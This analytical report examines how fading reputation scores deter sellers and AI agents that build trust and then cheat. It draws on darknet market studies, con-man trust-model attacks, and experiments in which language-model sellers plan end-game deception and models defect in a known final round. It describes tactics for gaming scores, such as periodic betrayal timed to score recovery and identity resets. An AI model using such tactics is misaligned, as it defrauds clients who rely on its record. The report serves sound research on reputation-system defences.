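*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (Janetos and Tilly, 2017) shows how much of the link between bad ratings and sellers leaving could arise without planned cheating. Janetos and Tilly collected 572,266 reviews of 1,482 sellers on Agora, a market on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can reach only through anonymising software. Sellers with low ratings were more likely to leave.

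In Janetos and Tilly's model, a seller's quality is fixed and it decides only when to quit, not whether to cheat. Buyers learn little from early reviews, so good and bad sellers start out charging similar prices. As reviews accumulate, prices fall for bad sellers and they leave. Janetos and Tilly estimate that when a young cannabis seller's rating falls from 5.00 to 4.99, a low-quality seller loses 11% of its expected future profit and a high-quality seller loses only 2%. The model fits the exits well, but we can't conclude from this that planned cheating was rare, because the model assumes that sellers can't choose to cheat.

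### Sellers that get paid before delivery

Darknet markets give sellers a better opportunity to cheat than eBay did, because customers pay in bitcoin and can't go to court if the goods don't arrive. The platform usually holds the payment in escrow until the parcel arrives. But *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) reports that some sellers, particularly those with good reputations, got buyers to "finalise early", or release the money before the goods arrived. A good reputation then removes the main safeguard against theft, so cheating becomes more tempting as trust grows, as Liu and Skrzypacz's model of reputation bubbles also assumes.

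Even so, most sellers delivered. Bhaskar and colleagues studied more than 1.5 million drug sales and found that buyers gave bad ratings to between 1.2% and 2.9% of them, depending on the platform. They classified the reasons for 32,574 negative ratings:

| Reason for the negative rating | Share |
|---|---|
| Delivery problems | 60.2% |
| Scams | 28.7% |
| Product quality | 6.6% |
| Unclear | 4.4% |

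The true share of scams could be higher, because a buyer whose parcel never arrives can't tell whether the seller posted it.

Bad ratings reduced these sellers' sales. When 10% of a seller's ratings in one month were bad, its sales were about 20% lower the next month. Sellers with poor records were also more likely to leave, which could be because they had planned to or because they had bad luck.

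If sellers leave after their ratings have declined, a low score should warn buyers that a seller is about to go. In *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, Cuevas and Christin (2024) tested this on eight darknet markets that operated between 2011 and 2023. In seven of them, a score one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with a 33% to 64% lower risk of disappearing at any given time in a seller's career.

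Ratings were much less useful as a short-term warning that a seller would leave. In most markets, the fifth of sellers with the lowest scores left only slightly sooner than a random fifth. Cuevas and Christin did better with a model that combined ratings with revenue, prices and the range of goods on offer. Its high-risk group left sooner than the low-score group in every market.

Sellers who plan to cheat at the end would produce this pattern, because they keep their scores high until then. But sellers who retire or move to another market may also leave with good scores. Cuevas and Christin recorded when sales stopped but did not check whether the last customers received their goods.

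### The cost of starting again

How much a bad rating matters also depends on how much a seller loses by abandoning its name. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, estimated this by following sellers that had to start again elsewhere without their ratings after a large darknet market suddenly disappeared. Their prices fell by up to 9% on average, and ratings and prices recovered after about three months.

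That is a small penalty. A seller that charged 9% less for the full three months would lose about eight days' revenue, or about four days' if the discount shrank steadily to zero. Janetos and Tilly report that Agora charged around $500 to open a seller's account. A seller whose customers paid early could cover both costs by taking payment for a week or two of orders and sending nothing.

This estimate is probably too low for a seller that cheats. It counts the lower prices but not any sales the seller lost while it had few ratings. The sellers in the study had also done nothing wrong, so they could tell their regular customers where to find them, which a seller that had just cheated its customers could not do.

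But where an identity reset is this cheap, keeping bad ratings for longer adds little deterrence.

### When the operator runs away

Market operators carried out the best-known exit scams on the dark web. An operator that holds customers' money in escrow can shut the site and keep the money. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the operators of Evolution, then the largest market, reputedly took more than $12 million when they closed it in March 2015. Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts* reports that Abacus, the highest-grossing Western market, went offline in July 2025, probably in another exit scam. The analysts it cites think the operator wanted to leave before attracting police attention.

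An earlier case, Sheep Marketplace, resembles a late defection set off by a sudden rise in the stakes. After the FBI closed the Silk Road market in October 2013, many of its sellers moved to this smaller site, where the number of drug listings almost doubled in two weeks, from 4,358 to 8,457. The operators then disappeared with the money in escrow and in users' accounts. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, Black Market Reloaded also closed after a similar rush of new business, but its operators announced the closure in advance and gave users time to withdraw their money.

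Until then, customers would have struggled to tell the two operators apart. The markets' rating systems covered sellers, not operators, so a longer or shorter memory for ratings would have made no difference. Dividing control of the money could have helped. Under "multi-signature" escrow, two of the three parties (buyer, seller and platform) must agree before anyone can take the payment. Bhaskar and colleagues found that traders hardly ever used it, possibly because it took more effort.

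### When people expect the end

The theory of the last round predicts that trust will collapse if everyone knows the end is coming. Something close to a test of this occurred when the administrator of one darknet market warned users that a former administrator intended to scam them. *Risk Avoidance Behavior on Darknet Marketplaces* compares activity before and after the warning. In the following month, sellers posted fewer advertisements and customers spent less.

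Both sides therefore pulled back when they feared a betrayal. But the study measured how much people traded, so it can't show whether the remaining sellers became less honest. The danger also came from a former administrator, not the sellers. Camerer and Weigelt's laboratory lending games remain better evidence of how a known end affects conduct, because the experimenters could see whether each borrower repaid or defaulted.

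### What buyers could see

eBay's sellers had long records, and some of them still left behind a burst of complaints. A long record clearly doesn't prevent this. Whether a shorter one would have done better depends partly on how buyers read the score.

A change to eBay's website shows that the way ratings are displayed can affect prices. Until March 2003, bidders saw a seller's total score next to its name, which was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negatives. To find the percentage of negatives, they had to open another page and work it out. eBay then began to show the percentage of positive ratings directly. Before the change, Cabral and Hortaçsu found no reliable link between a seller's share of negatives and the prices it got. Afterwards, the estimated effect on price of one extra percentage point of negatives shifted downwards by about 16 percentage points.

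The comparison covers only about two weeks of auctions after the change, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The ratings had been public all along, but buyers apparently ignored information that took some effort to find, so a platform can make them overlook old ratings without deleting any.

The table shows what different windows, including one of 500 ratings like Uber's, would have revealed about the departing eBay sellers, assuming their earlier ratings arrived at their career average rate.

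| Share of bad ratings after the last sale | All ratings | Last 500 | Last 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average seller that left | 1.6% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Seller with 11 negatives in its last 25 sales | 0.6% | 2.8% | 44% |

A window of 25 ratings makes the worst-case seller obvious, and even a window of 500 more than quadruples that seller's share of bad ratings, but a window of 500 shows almost nothing for the average departing seller.

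A window of 25 sales would also raise many false alarms. Suppose buyers avoided any seller with a bad rating in the last 25 sales. If every departing seller had the average rate of bad ratings, 4.38%, buyers would avoid about 67% of them by the end, but also about 33% of sellers carrying on as usual with a rate of 1.61%.

The warning comes too late for some customers, because a buyer can complain only after discovering the problem, and by then the seller may have taken payment for many more orders. A short window can only limit how long the seller keeps finding new victims under the same name.

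None of these studies compares sellers under longer and shorter records, so they don't show that forgetting deters anyone from cheating before leaving. To find out, a platform would have to change the record length for some sellers and not others, then compare how both groups treated their last customers. It would also need to know what happened in each sale, not just the ratings, because changing the record length could change how often buyers leave ratings.

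### What carries over to AI agents

The darknet markets resemble an open marketplace for AI agents. In both, the parties are strangers, the client can't easily sue the other side, and much depends on ratings left by people the client has never met. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes supervising trusted agents less closely, which is rather like paying a trusted drug seller before delivery.

Between 22% and 38% of the eBay sellers, depending on what they sold, had started out mainly as buyers. Cabral and Hortaçsu cite anecdotal evidence that good ratings are easier to earn as a buyer, and that people reading a seller's history don't separate purchases from sales. Sellers with more negative ratings were less likely to have started this way, so it wasn't a sign of dishonesty. But an AI agent planning to defect late could earn its ratings the same way, on jobs where it had no opportunity to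 steal, and clients would learn little from those ratings.

Starting over is likely to be much easier for an AI agent than for a human seller. A human seller must serve customers under a new name for months before its prices recover. An AI agent that finishes a job in minutes could collect hundreds of ratings in days, and its operator could prepare several identities at once and use them up one at a time. Human sellers may also hold back because they feel guilty or fear arrest. An agent's operator may share those feelings, but software that acts with little supervision need not. The exit rates on eBay and Agora are therefore weak evidence of how often AI agents would cheat and leave.

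An AI agent's conduct can also change faster than a human seller's. If its operator replaces the underlying model overnight, hundreds of old ratings may describe a system that is no longer in use. A short window would help clients notice a change for the worse, whether or not the operator intended it.

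## How do fading scores fare against software agents that build trust and then cheat?

Ratings can't show whether an eBay seller planned its last bad sales or ran into trouble. Experiments with software agents avoid this problem because the experimenters either write the agent's plan or can ask the agent what it intends to do. Most use agents that follow a fixed script, but a few recent ones use language models that decide for themselves whether to cheat.

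### Cheating on a schedule

*Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2009) describes a scripted agent called the con-man, which behaves well a fixed number of times, cheats once and then repeats the cycle. This is a simple form of milking. Salehi-Abari and White imagine an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and keeps a reputation above 90%.

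They ran the con-man for 400 interactions against each of three scoring formulas. Two of these, Regret and FIRE, are weighted averages in which a good rating counts as 1, a bad one as −1, and recent ratings weigh more. Regret's weights rise in a straight line, so the 400th rating counts twice as much as the 200th. In FIRE, a rating's weight halves every five interactions.

| Honest jobs before each betrayal | Con-man's settled score under Regret | Con-man's lowest score under FIRE |
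|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

FIRE's score drops more sharply after a betrayal, but it also recovers quickly. At its lowest point in the cycle, just after a betrayal, the score is 0.74, which corresponds to 87% good ratings. After 20 or more honest jobs it is close to 1 again, so the next victim sees hardly any trace of the previous betrayal.

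The experiment shows what happens to the con-man's score but not how much the con-man could steal. The simulated victim copied the con-man's last move and never used the score to decide whether to deal with the con-man.

Salehi-Abari and White later worked out how many honest jobs a con-man needs in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*. Under the Beta score, an agent that wants a score of T each time it cheats needs T/(1 − T) honest jobs per betrayal. For a score of 0.9, that is nine jobs, however many clients the agent has already cheated.

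### What fading changes

Their formula for FIRE gives a similar result for a fading average. Suppose clients deal with an agent only while at least 90% of its ratings, weighted by age, are good. With a half-life of 20 jobs, each new rating makes up 3.4% of the total weight. An agent at exactly 90% that cheats once drops to 86.9%, and each honest job then reduces the weight of its bad ratings by 3.4%. It needs eight honest jobs to get back to at least 90%, compared with nine if ratings didn't fade.

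The table compares this steady cycle with a plan in which an agent does 400 honest jobs and then cheats every client until its score falls below 90%.

| Forgetting rule | Betrayals in a row after 400 honest jobs | Honest jobs needed between single betrayals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing forgotten | 45 | 9 |
| Half-life of 100 jobs | 15 | 9 |
| Half-life of 20 jobs | 4 | 8 |
| Half-life of 5 jobs | 1 | 6 |
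| Window of 20 jobs | 3 | 6 |

Forgetting works very well against the run of betrayals. An agent with a long good record can cheat 45 victims if nothing fades, but only four if the half-life is 20 jobs. Forgetting slightly helps the cheat in the steady cycle, because the faster old records fade, the sooner the agent can cheat again.

Keeping the half-life secret wouldn't solve this. Salehi-Abari and White rate FIRE as somewhat safer than Regret because the con-man has to know how fast the score fades. But by their formula, nine honest jobs per betrayal are enough to stay at 90% whatever the half-life, so a con-man that doesn't know the half-life can use nine.

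The Beta formula makes the cycle a little harder to sustain, because it adds one good and one bad entry that never fade to every record. With a half-life of 20 jobs, the con-man needs 11 honest jobs per betrayal instead of eight. The two entries also stop a flawless agent from scoring above 0.97.

In all these cases the con-man cheats roughly one client in ten, which is what a 90% cut-off allows. Clients might accept that rate if they would lose little from a betrayal, but those who would lose a lot need a higher cut-off or some way to stop the con-man from choosing which client to cheat.

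### Making each betrayal harder to repair

Salehi-Abari and White illustrate their remedy with two bakers, Carol and Alice, who buy flour from the same mill. Both start with 50 kg a day and double the order after ten good deliveries, and the mill then sends bad flour. Carol goes back to 50 kg and doubles her order again after another ten good deliveries, so the mill can repeat the trick forever. Alice cuts her order to 40 kg and requires 20 good deliveries before increasing it. She gets stricter each time, and after five rounds she cancels the contract.

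They added Alice's rule to the third formula they had tested, by Yu and Singh, which raises trust slowly after good conduct and lowers it sharply after bad. In the original version, with their settings, a betrayal takes about 14 honest jobs to repair, and the hundredth betrayal takes no longer to repair than the first. In the new version, each betrayal increases the next penalty and reduces the credit for later honest work.

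Each betrayal then takes many more honest jobs to repair than the last. In the version that Salehi-Abari and White analysed mathematically, an agent that cheats whenever its trust reaches 0.9 needs about 43 honest jobs to repair its first betrayal, 180 to repair the second and 1,000 to repair the third. They prove that the number keeps growing with every cycle, so no fixed schedule works forever. In the simulations, the con-man ended up with a low trust value on every schedule they tried, from five to 40 honest jobs per betrayal, although detection took longer on the longer schedules.

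This remedy works because part of the record never fades. The trust value can recover, but the penalty setting only grows, so it acts as a permanent count of past betrayals. The con-man experiments therefore support forgetting good conduct faster than bad, which also worked best for deterrence in the earlier section on separate record lengths.

The rule penalizes an honest agent's accidental failures just as heavily. An agent that fails by chance about once in 100 jobs could regain the trust lost in its first failure before the next one, but probably not the trust lost in its second. The rule also offers no protection against an agent that cheats once and leaves. Salehi-Abari and White exclude that case from the start because they doubt anyone can predict whether a cooperative agent will cheat. They aim only to stop it from cheating again.

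### Waiting for good news to spread

A cheat can also exploit the time that a bad rating takes to reach other clients. Kerr and Cohen's simulated seller cheated for 15 days while the complaints were still on their way. Sirur and Muller's *The Reputation Lag Attack* models this tactic mathematically. In their model, users pass on news about an attacker at random times, and each user deals with the attacker as long as the reports they have heard are good enough on balance.

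If users give old and new reports the same weight, the attacker's best plan is always to do all its honest work first, wait for the good reports to spread, and then cheat as many users as it can before the bad reports reach them. The proof takes any other plan and swaps a betrayal with the honest action right after it. This gives the good report more time to spread and the bad report less, so the swap can't hurt the attacker.

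The argument depends on old good reports keeping their full value, so that an attacker loses nothing by waiting. If reports fade, it loses some of the credit it is waiting to use. Sirur and Muller therefore suggest fading as a simple defence, but they didn't test it. An attacker could respond by doing its honest work closer to the theft, or by continuing to work honestly while the reports spread, which takes more effort than waiting but doesn't prevent the theft.

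They also prove that faster communication between users never hurts the users. Where the platform can manage it, this may be a better remedy, since it shortens the attack without erasing anyone's record. Finding the attacker's best possible plan is computationally very hard, but an attacker can profit without the best plan.

### A score that halves in three days

Cairn, the rating platform for AI agents and tools, uses one of the fastest-fading scores in current use. Chard and colleagues describe how it works in four steps:

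1. Each rating is a number *s* between 0 and 1. It adds *s* to the agent's good evidence, G, and 1 − *s* to its bad evidence, B.
2. G and B both halve every three days.
3. The platform computes an average, μ = (G + 1)/(G + B + 2), which is the Beta score.
4. It also computes a confidence, c = (G + B)/(G + B + 3), and reports the score c·μ + (1 − c)/2.

The last step, shrinkage, pulls the score towards a neutral 0.5 when there is little recent evidence, so one rating can't move a newcomer very far. For example, a single rating of zero gives a new agent a score of 0.46.

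Suppose an agent does flawless work and gets one perfect rating a day. Each day the old evidence shrinks by 21% and the new rating adds 1, so the good evidence levels off at about 4.85. The average is then 0.85 and the confidence 0.62, which gives a score of 0.72 just after each rating and 0.68 just before the next. The score never rises above 0.72, however long the agent keeps this up. With ten perfect ratings a day, the score would level off at about 0.95, so it partly measures how busy an agent is.

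This limits how much trust an agent can build up. If the daily agent starts to cheat every client, its score falls to 0.5 after three betrayals in three days. Without fading, an agent with 100 perfect ratings would have to cheat 100 clients before its score fell that far.

A single betrayal is much harder to see. It lowers the daily agent's score to 0.63 instead of 0.72, and after ten honest days the score is within 0.01 of what it would be if the agent had never cheated. If an agent cheated on every eleventh job, its score would return to 0.71 before each betrayal, and a client who checked only then could hardly tell it from an honest agent.

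Chard and colleagues tested the score in a simulation with six kinds of scripted agent, averaging the results over 100 runs. Within the simulated period, the platform detected 95% of the camouflage agents, which turn bad after a series of correct answers. It detected the rest in a longer simulation. The platform had to flag camouflage agents again whenever the evidence against them faded (see the earlier section on deterrence).

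That is a good result, but the camouflage agent is an easy opponent. Once it turns bad it stays bad, so every later job produces another rating of zero. It doesn't check its score, stop cheating when the score gets low, or save its wrong answers for the clients who would lose most. None of the six scripts was designed around the score, so we can't tell from the simulation how Cairn would cope with an agent that cheats only on every eleventh job.

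Detection also depended heavily on how agents chose partners. According to the same earlier section, when the other agents applied a strict filter, the platform's F1 score for identifying agents that always answered wrongly was only 0.07. An F1 score is high only if the platform catches most of the bad agents and rarely flags good ones. The filter refused any partner with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2. One rating of zero was enough to exclude a newcomer, so most liars never collected enough bad ratings for the platform to flag them.

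The filter may still have protected the agents that used it, because a liar that nobody hires can't do much harm, even if the platform has never identified it. The danger comes later, when the little evidence against the liar has faded and a less careful client mistakes it for an unknown agent.

Dishonest raters are a more serious threat. Some of the scripted agents gave every other agent a rating of zero. While they were a minority, the platform almost never flagged an honest agent by mistake, but as they approached half of all raters it began to flag nearly every honest agent. A short half-life could make this attack easier on a real platform, because the attackers only have to outnumber the honest raters of the last few days.

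Warnings are also harder to find on Cairn than recommendations. In a test on real ratings, Chard and colleagues searched the platform using task descriptions and checked whether the tool an agent had used appeared in the first five results. Tools with mostly bad ratings appeared 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the others.

### Sellers that decide for themselves

Scripted agents can't show whether an AI agent would choose to cheat. Lei and colleagues studied this in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated marketplace in which the language model GPT-4o ran ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. The sellers knew the number of rounds and had instructions to maximise total profit, but no instruction to cheat.

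In each round, a seller could make high-quality goods for $4 each or low-quality goods for $2, up to a budget of $18. The platform fixed the prices at $8 and $3. A seller could advertise a low-quality item as high-quality and make a $6 profit, instead of the $4 profit on a genuine high-quality item. Buyers discovered the quality only after paying, and then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

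In half of the comparison, sellers could also attach a warrant to an item. To claim high quality, a seller put $8 in escrow, and a buyer who felt cheated could pay $1 to challenge the claim. If the claim was false, the buyer received the seller's $8. A cheating seller who was challenged lost $2 on the sale instead of gaining $6. If buyers challenge false claims more than a quarter of the time, selling high-quality goods honestly earns more on average than cheating.

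| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Counterfeit sales | 46 | 14 |
| Counterfeits as a share of sales | 13% | 3% |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total benefit to buyers | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants cut the number of counterfeits by more than two-thirds and left both sides better off. The number varied a lot between the five runs, so they give only a rough idea of the effect. Lei and colleagues also let the sellers exchange messages and used that channel to put them under financial pressure. Warrants reduced cheating to almost nothing when sellers faced higher platform fees or a debt crisis, but made little difference in a price war (8.0 counterfeits with warrants and 9.8 without).

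The sellers also answered questions about their plans before they acted. In the market with ratings only, every seller in every run expressed an intention to exploit the end of the game. About 63% were interested in dropping a bad identity and starting again, 43% in cheating before the first ratings appeared, and 23% in building a reputation on cheap items and then cheating on expensive ones.

The 100% figure measures what the sellers said they would do, and it greatly overstates how much they cheated at the end. If all ten had carried out an exit plan in full, the last round could have contained 90 counterfeits, nine from each seller. In fact, the number of low-quality goods of any kind was highest in the first round, at 48, and then stayed between about 10 and 13 per round. Lei and colleagues do report that sellers' reasoning turned more towards deception in later rounds.

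The sellers were also much more honest than their incentives required. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item on offer, so bad ratings didn't reduce a seller's income. Nine counterfeits earned a seller $54 a round, compared with $16 for four genuine high-quality items. A seller that cared only about profit would have sold only counterfeits from the first round.

For the same reason, the experiment can't test forgetting. The ratings were running totals that never expired, and counting them differently could not have changed a seller's income. Lei and colleagues propose a follow-up in which buyers have less to spend, so that sellers with bad ratings lose sales. Giving some of those markets a fading score would be a small addition.

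The warrants deter cheating as strongly in the last round as in the first, which no rating can do, because the seller loses the escrow in the same round in which it cheats. The escrow has to match what the agent could steal. Eight dollars is enough for an $8 item, but the bookkeeping agent that stole $50,000 would have had to post about $50,000, or about $100,000 if it expected to get away with the theft half the time.

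Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Ev-Trust*, 2025) simulated a market in which trust does affect income. Language-model agents sell services to one another, and buyers choose the provider they trust most and pay more if that trust is above a threshold. The system also compares each answer with the agent's past answers and treats a sudden change as a warning. This check uses old entries that a short window would discard. Wang and colleagues report that malicious strategies died out.

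However, the experiment's design makes this outcome more likely. When an agent estimates what a strategy will earn, the formula adds a bonus for being trusted. As written, that bonus doesn't shrink as the last round approaches, though a real agent on its last job would have no reason to count it. The experiment also doesn't compare different speeds of forgetting.

### Language models in the last round

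Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models defect when they know a game is about to end. In the largest, reported in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The prisoner's dilemma and similar games ran for ten rounds, a number given in the instructions. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in the last round, where people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time.

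The models cooperated at very different rates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in every round through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the reputation-building described by Kreps and colleagues, in which a player cooperates to gain the other side's trust and then exploits it at the end. Gemini's written reasoning fits this, as it often mentioned trust and reputation up to the ninth round and switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in the tenth.

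The 57% is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not be inclined to apply backward induction here. Some of the opponents followed fixed scripts that defected often, which probably explains part of the drop from 100%. Claude cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated but only 4.5% of the time after a defection. The frontier models also played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

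The comparison between Claude and Gemini matters most for trust records. A client who watched either model deal with a cooperative partner for nine rounds would have seen mostly cooperation. The client could not have told from either a full record or a fading one that one model was certain to defect in the tenth round and the other was not.

Smaller models seem to reason about the end differently. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers models with up to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The largest model cooperated less when the game had a known end than when any round could be the last. But it reacted only to the game being finite, not to how many rounds were left, and none of the models worked backwards from the last round.

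*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) shows a more gradual breakdown. Two players each choose a number, and they do best together if both choose 3.75. One language-model agent moved up to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round it chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to an opponent at 4.5. Earlier, after the experimenters made its opponent defect in round 6, the same agent retaliated but returned to 3.75 as soon as the opponent made a concession in round 7. Agents that forgive this quickly could undo the effect of a long record, because the record deters betrayal only if clients act on old betrayals.

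Models cooperate much more steadily when they don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the prisoner's dilemma always lasted 15 rounds, but the players saw only the number of the current round. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. This fits the theory, since a player that expects more rounds still has something to lose by defecting.

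In theory, sharing information about past conduct doesn't prevent defection if everyone knows which round is the last. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies gossip among self-interested language-model agents, proves that they should then defect in every round, by the same backward induction that Selten applied to the chain store. Experimenters can hide which round is the last, but a marketplace can't, because the agent or its operator usually decides when to leave. The agent may therefore know which job is its last when nobody else does.

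None of these experiments gave language models a fading score and let them plan around it, which would be the most direct test of whether forgetting deters them. The experimenters would have to tell the agents how quickly entries expire, make sales depend on the score, and vary both the half-life and the size of the largest job. They would also have to count actual betrayals, because the TruthMarketTwin sellers' stated plans poorly predicted what they did.

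Results from one model may not carry over to its successors. Affonso found that cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. These shifts support the earlier point that old ratings can mislead clients once an operator has replaced an agent's underlying model. Newer models have since replaced most of those Affonso tested. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, so a record earned in tests may not predict how they behave elsewhere.

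## What does forgetting cost a system that really is reliable?

A forgetting rule applies to every agent on a platform, so it also limits how much good conduct an agent that would never cheat can prove.

### The most a fading record can prove

Suppose each new job multiplies the weight of every earlier entry by 0.99, a half-life of 69 jobs. The total weight, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ..., never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After 30,000 flawless jobs, an agent's score therefore rests on no more evidence than 100 unfaded ratings.

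After 100 jobs without a failure, a client still can't tell a flawless agent from one that fails on one job in 40. An agent that fails on a share *f* of its jobs gets through n jobs without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)^n. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *f* that would make such a run less than 5% likely, which leaves an upper limit of about 3/n. With n = 100 the limit is about 3%, and one failure in 40 jobs is a rate of only 2.5%.

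| Forgetting rule | Most evidence a flawless agent can have, in jobs | Highest failure rate a client can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 20 jobs | 20 | 14% |
| Half-life of 20 jobs | 29 | 10% |
| Half-life of 69 jobs | 100 | 3% |
| Window of 500 jobs | 500 | 0.6% |
| Nothing forgotten, after 30,000 jobs | 30,000 | 0.01% |

It takes about 30,000 jobs without a failure to show that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 jobs. Under decay, that much evidence can accumulate only if the half-life is longer than about 20,800 jobs. In principle, a client could learn more from an exact score, because a decayed score of exactly 100% means that the agent has never failed. But with the 0.99 rule, a failure 500 jobs ago lowers the score by less than 0.01 percentage points, a difference that is lost when the platform rounds the score.

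Rare, severe failures are the hardest to judge. Suppose half of all agents never fail and the other half make a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 jobs. An agent that makes such mistakes still has a 90% chance of completing 100 jobs without one, so a clean window of 100 jobs raises a client's confidence that an agent is safe only from 50% to 52%. A clean record of 3,000 jobs would raise it to 95%.

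This affects how much work a reliable agent can get. A cautious client might assume the highest failure rate consistent with the agent's record. Under the 0.99 rule, that client would risk at most $33 for each dollar it hoped to gain, however long the agent had worked without a mistake. If a full record showed 30,000 clean jobs, the client would risk about $10,000 for each dollar.

These figures are based on the assumption that failures are accidents and equally likely on every job. A long clean record is weak evidence about whether a system plans to defect, so forgetting mainly discards evidence about accidents.

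### Rarely used, paused and new

When entries fade with elapsed time, forgetting does the most harm to reliable systems that people seldom use. Take two flawless agents on a platform with a half-life of 30 days. One does ten jobs a day, and its evidence levels off at about 438 jobs. The other does one job a week and never has more than 6.7 jobs' worth. Clients can rule out a failure rate above 0.7% for the first agent, but only above 36% for the second. Their Beta scores just after a job settle at 0.998 and 0.89. The second agent might be a specialist in some rare legal procedure. Because its work is already flawless, it can raise its score only by finding more work, perhaps by taking trivial jobs to keep its record fresh.

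A pause can do similar damage. Under the rule in *Deliberative Curation*, an idle agent keeps its average score but loses about 1% of its evidence each round. This makes a good score easier to damage, though it also makes a bad one easier to repair. If an agent with 91 units of good evidence and 9 of bad gets one bad result, its score falls from 0.91 to 0.90. If the agent first pauses for 230 rounds, its evidence shrinks to a tenth, and the same result lowers its score to 0.83. The bad result may be undeserved. The protocol's simulation assumes that 15% of the feedback on agents' votes is wrong.

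The protocol gives agents with better records more weight in votes on which contributions to accept, so these losses can affect everyone who uses the shared knowledge base. *Deliberative Curation* warns that overly aggressive decay will lower the standing of honest agents that temporarily take part less, which could give dishonest agents a majority of the voting weight. Very active malicious agents could also keep their scores high through volume alone. Activity takes computing power, so agents with larger budgets gain more influence. The simulation did not vary the decay rate, so the size of these effects is unknown.

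Forgetting helps newcomers somewhat, because it stops established agents from building up an unlimited lead. With the 0.99 rule, a newcomer reaches 95% of the maximum evidence after about 300 jobs. But a newcomer that is more careful than its rivals can never get far ahead of them in score. If it spends money to cut its failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, its score will hardly change.

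Forgetting may discourage a reliable system from spending money to stay reliable. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies a well-known economic argument to AI agents that advertise their skills to one another. If buyers can't see which agents are reliable, they trust them all at the same average level. Reliable agents then earn nothing extra to cover the cost of being reliable, so they cut corners or leave, and average reliability falls. Mittal blames unverified advertisements and regards reputation as part of the solution. But if a record fades too fast to show differences in quality, buyers still can't tell which agents are reliable.

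Small failure rates also add up when agents pass work along a chain. In Mittal's example, three agents that are each right 85% of the time together produce a correct result only 61% of the time. Ten agents that each failed 3% of the time would produce a faulty result on about 26% of jobs. A client who relies on such a chain needs to know whether each agent's failure rate is 3% or 0.01%, but can't tell from a score with a half-life of 69 jobs.

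### When old evidence misleads

All these costs depend on the agent staying the same. If it changes, a platform has good reason to forget old entries even when nobody cheats.

Restaurants are a good test case, since a new chef or manager can quickly make one better or worse. *Optimal Aggregation of Consumer Ratings* (Dai, Jin and colleagues, 2012) studies 134,730 Yelp reviews of 4,101 Seattle restaurants. It estimates how much reviewers disagree about the same restaurant and how fast restaurants change, then calculates the weighting of reviews that best estimates a restaurant's current quality.

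A single review was very noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.92 to 0.98 stars. Quality drifted by 0.12 to 0.13 stars each quarter. Dai and colleagues put this at about half a star a year, which assumes the quarterly changes all go in the same direction. If the changes are independent, as their model assumes, the drift is about a quarter of a star a year.

Yelp showed a simple average, which gives the first review as much weight as the latest. By the end of Dai and colleagues' study, between 19% and 41% of restaurants had an average more than 0.15 stars away from the best estimate. The range is wide because ratings tended to fall as a restaurant got older, and the researchers couldn't tell whether restaurants were getting worse or reviewers harsher. The gap between the average and the best estimate grew as reviews accumulated, because each new review had less influence on the average.

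This supports gradual fading, but not short windows. Dai and colleagues also tried averages over the last 6, 12 and 18 months, and all three were further from the best estimate than the simple average. The median restaurant had only 14 reviews, so a short window often left out most of what was known about a restaurant.

The best speed of fading depends on how often ratings arrive. With a drift of 0.13 stars a quarter and noise of 0.95 stars, the standard formula for tracking a changing quantity gives these half-lives:

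| Reviews arrive | Best half-life in reviews | Best half-life in time |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 48 | 7 weeks |
| Once every three months | 5 | 15 months |

A platform that uses the same half-life in days for every system will therefore forget too slowly for busy systems, too fast for rarely used ones, or both. It could reduce the harm to the legal specialist by letting entries fade more slowly when a system has few of them.

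Recent entries can also be misleading. In one simulation, Dai and colleagues added a false review of 1.5 stars to a restaurant that deserved three. At first, the recency-weighted score was further from the truth than the simple average, but it recovered sooner.

Readers seem to want the platform to do this weighting. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, a later version of the study, 87% of 239 people surveyed said recent reviews should count for more, but only 34% said they looked at how a restaurant's ratings had changed.

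The study has no independent measure of how good the food was, so it compares the simple average with the model's own estimate. The model also assumes that restaurants don't change in response to their ratings, so it can show how fast a score should fade to stay accurate, but not whether fading makes anyone behave better.

### Forgetting when the system changes

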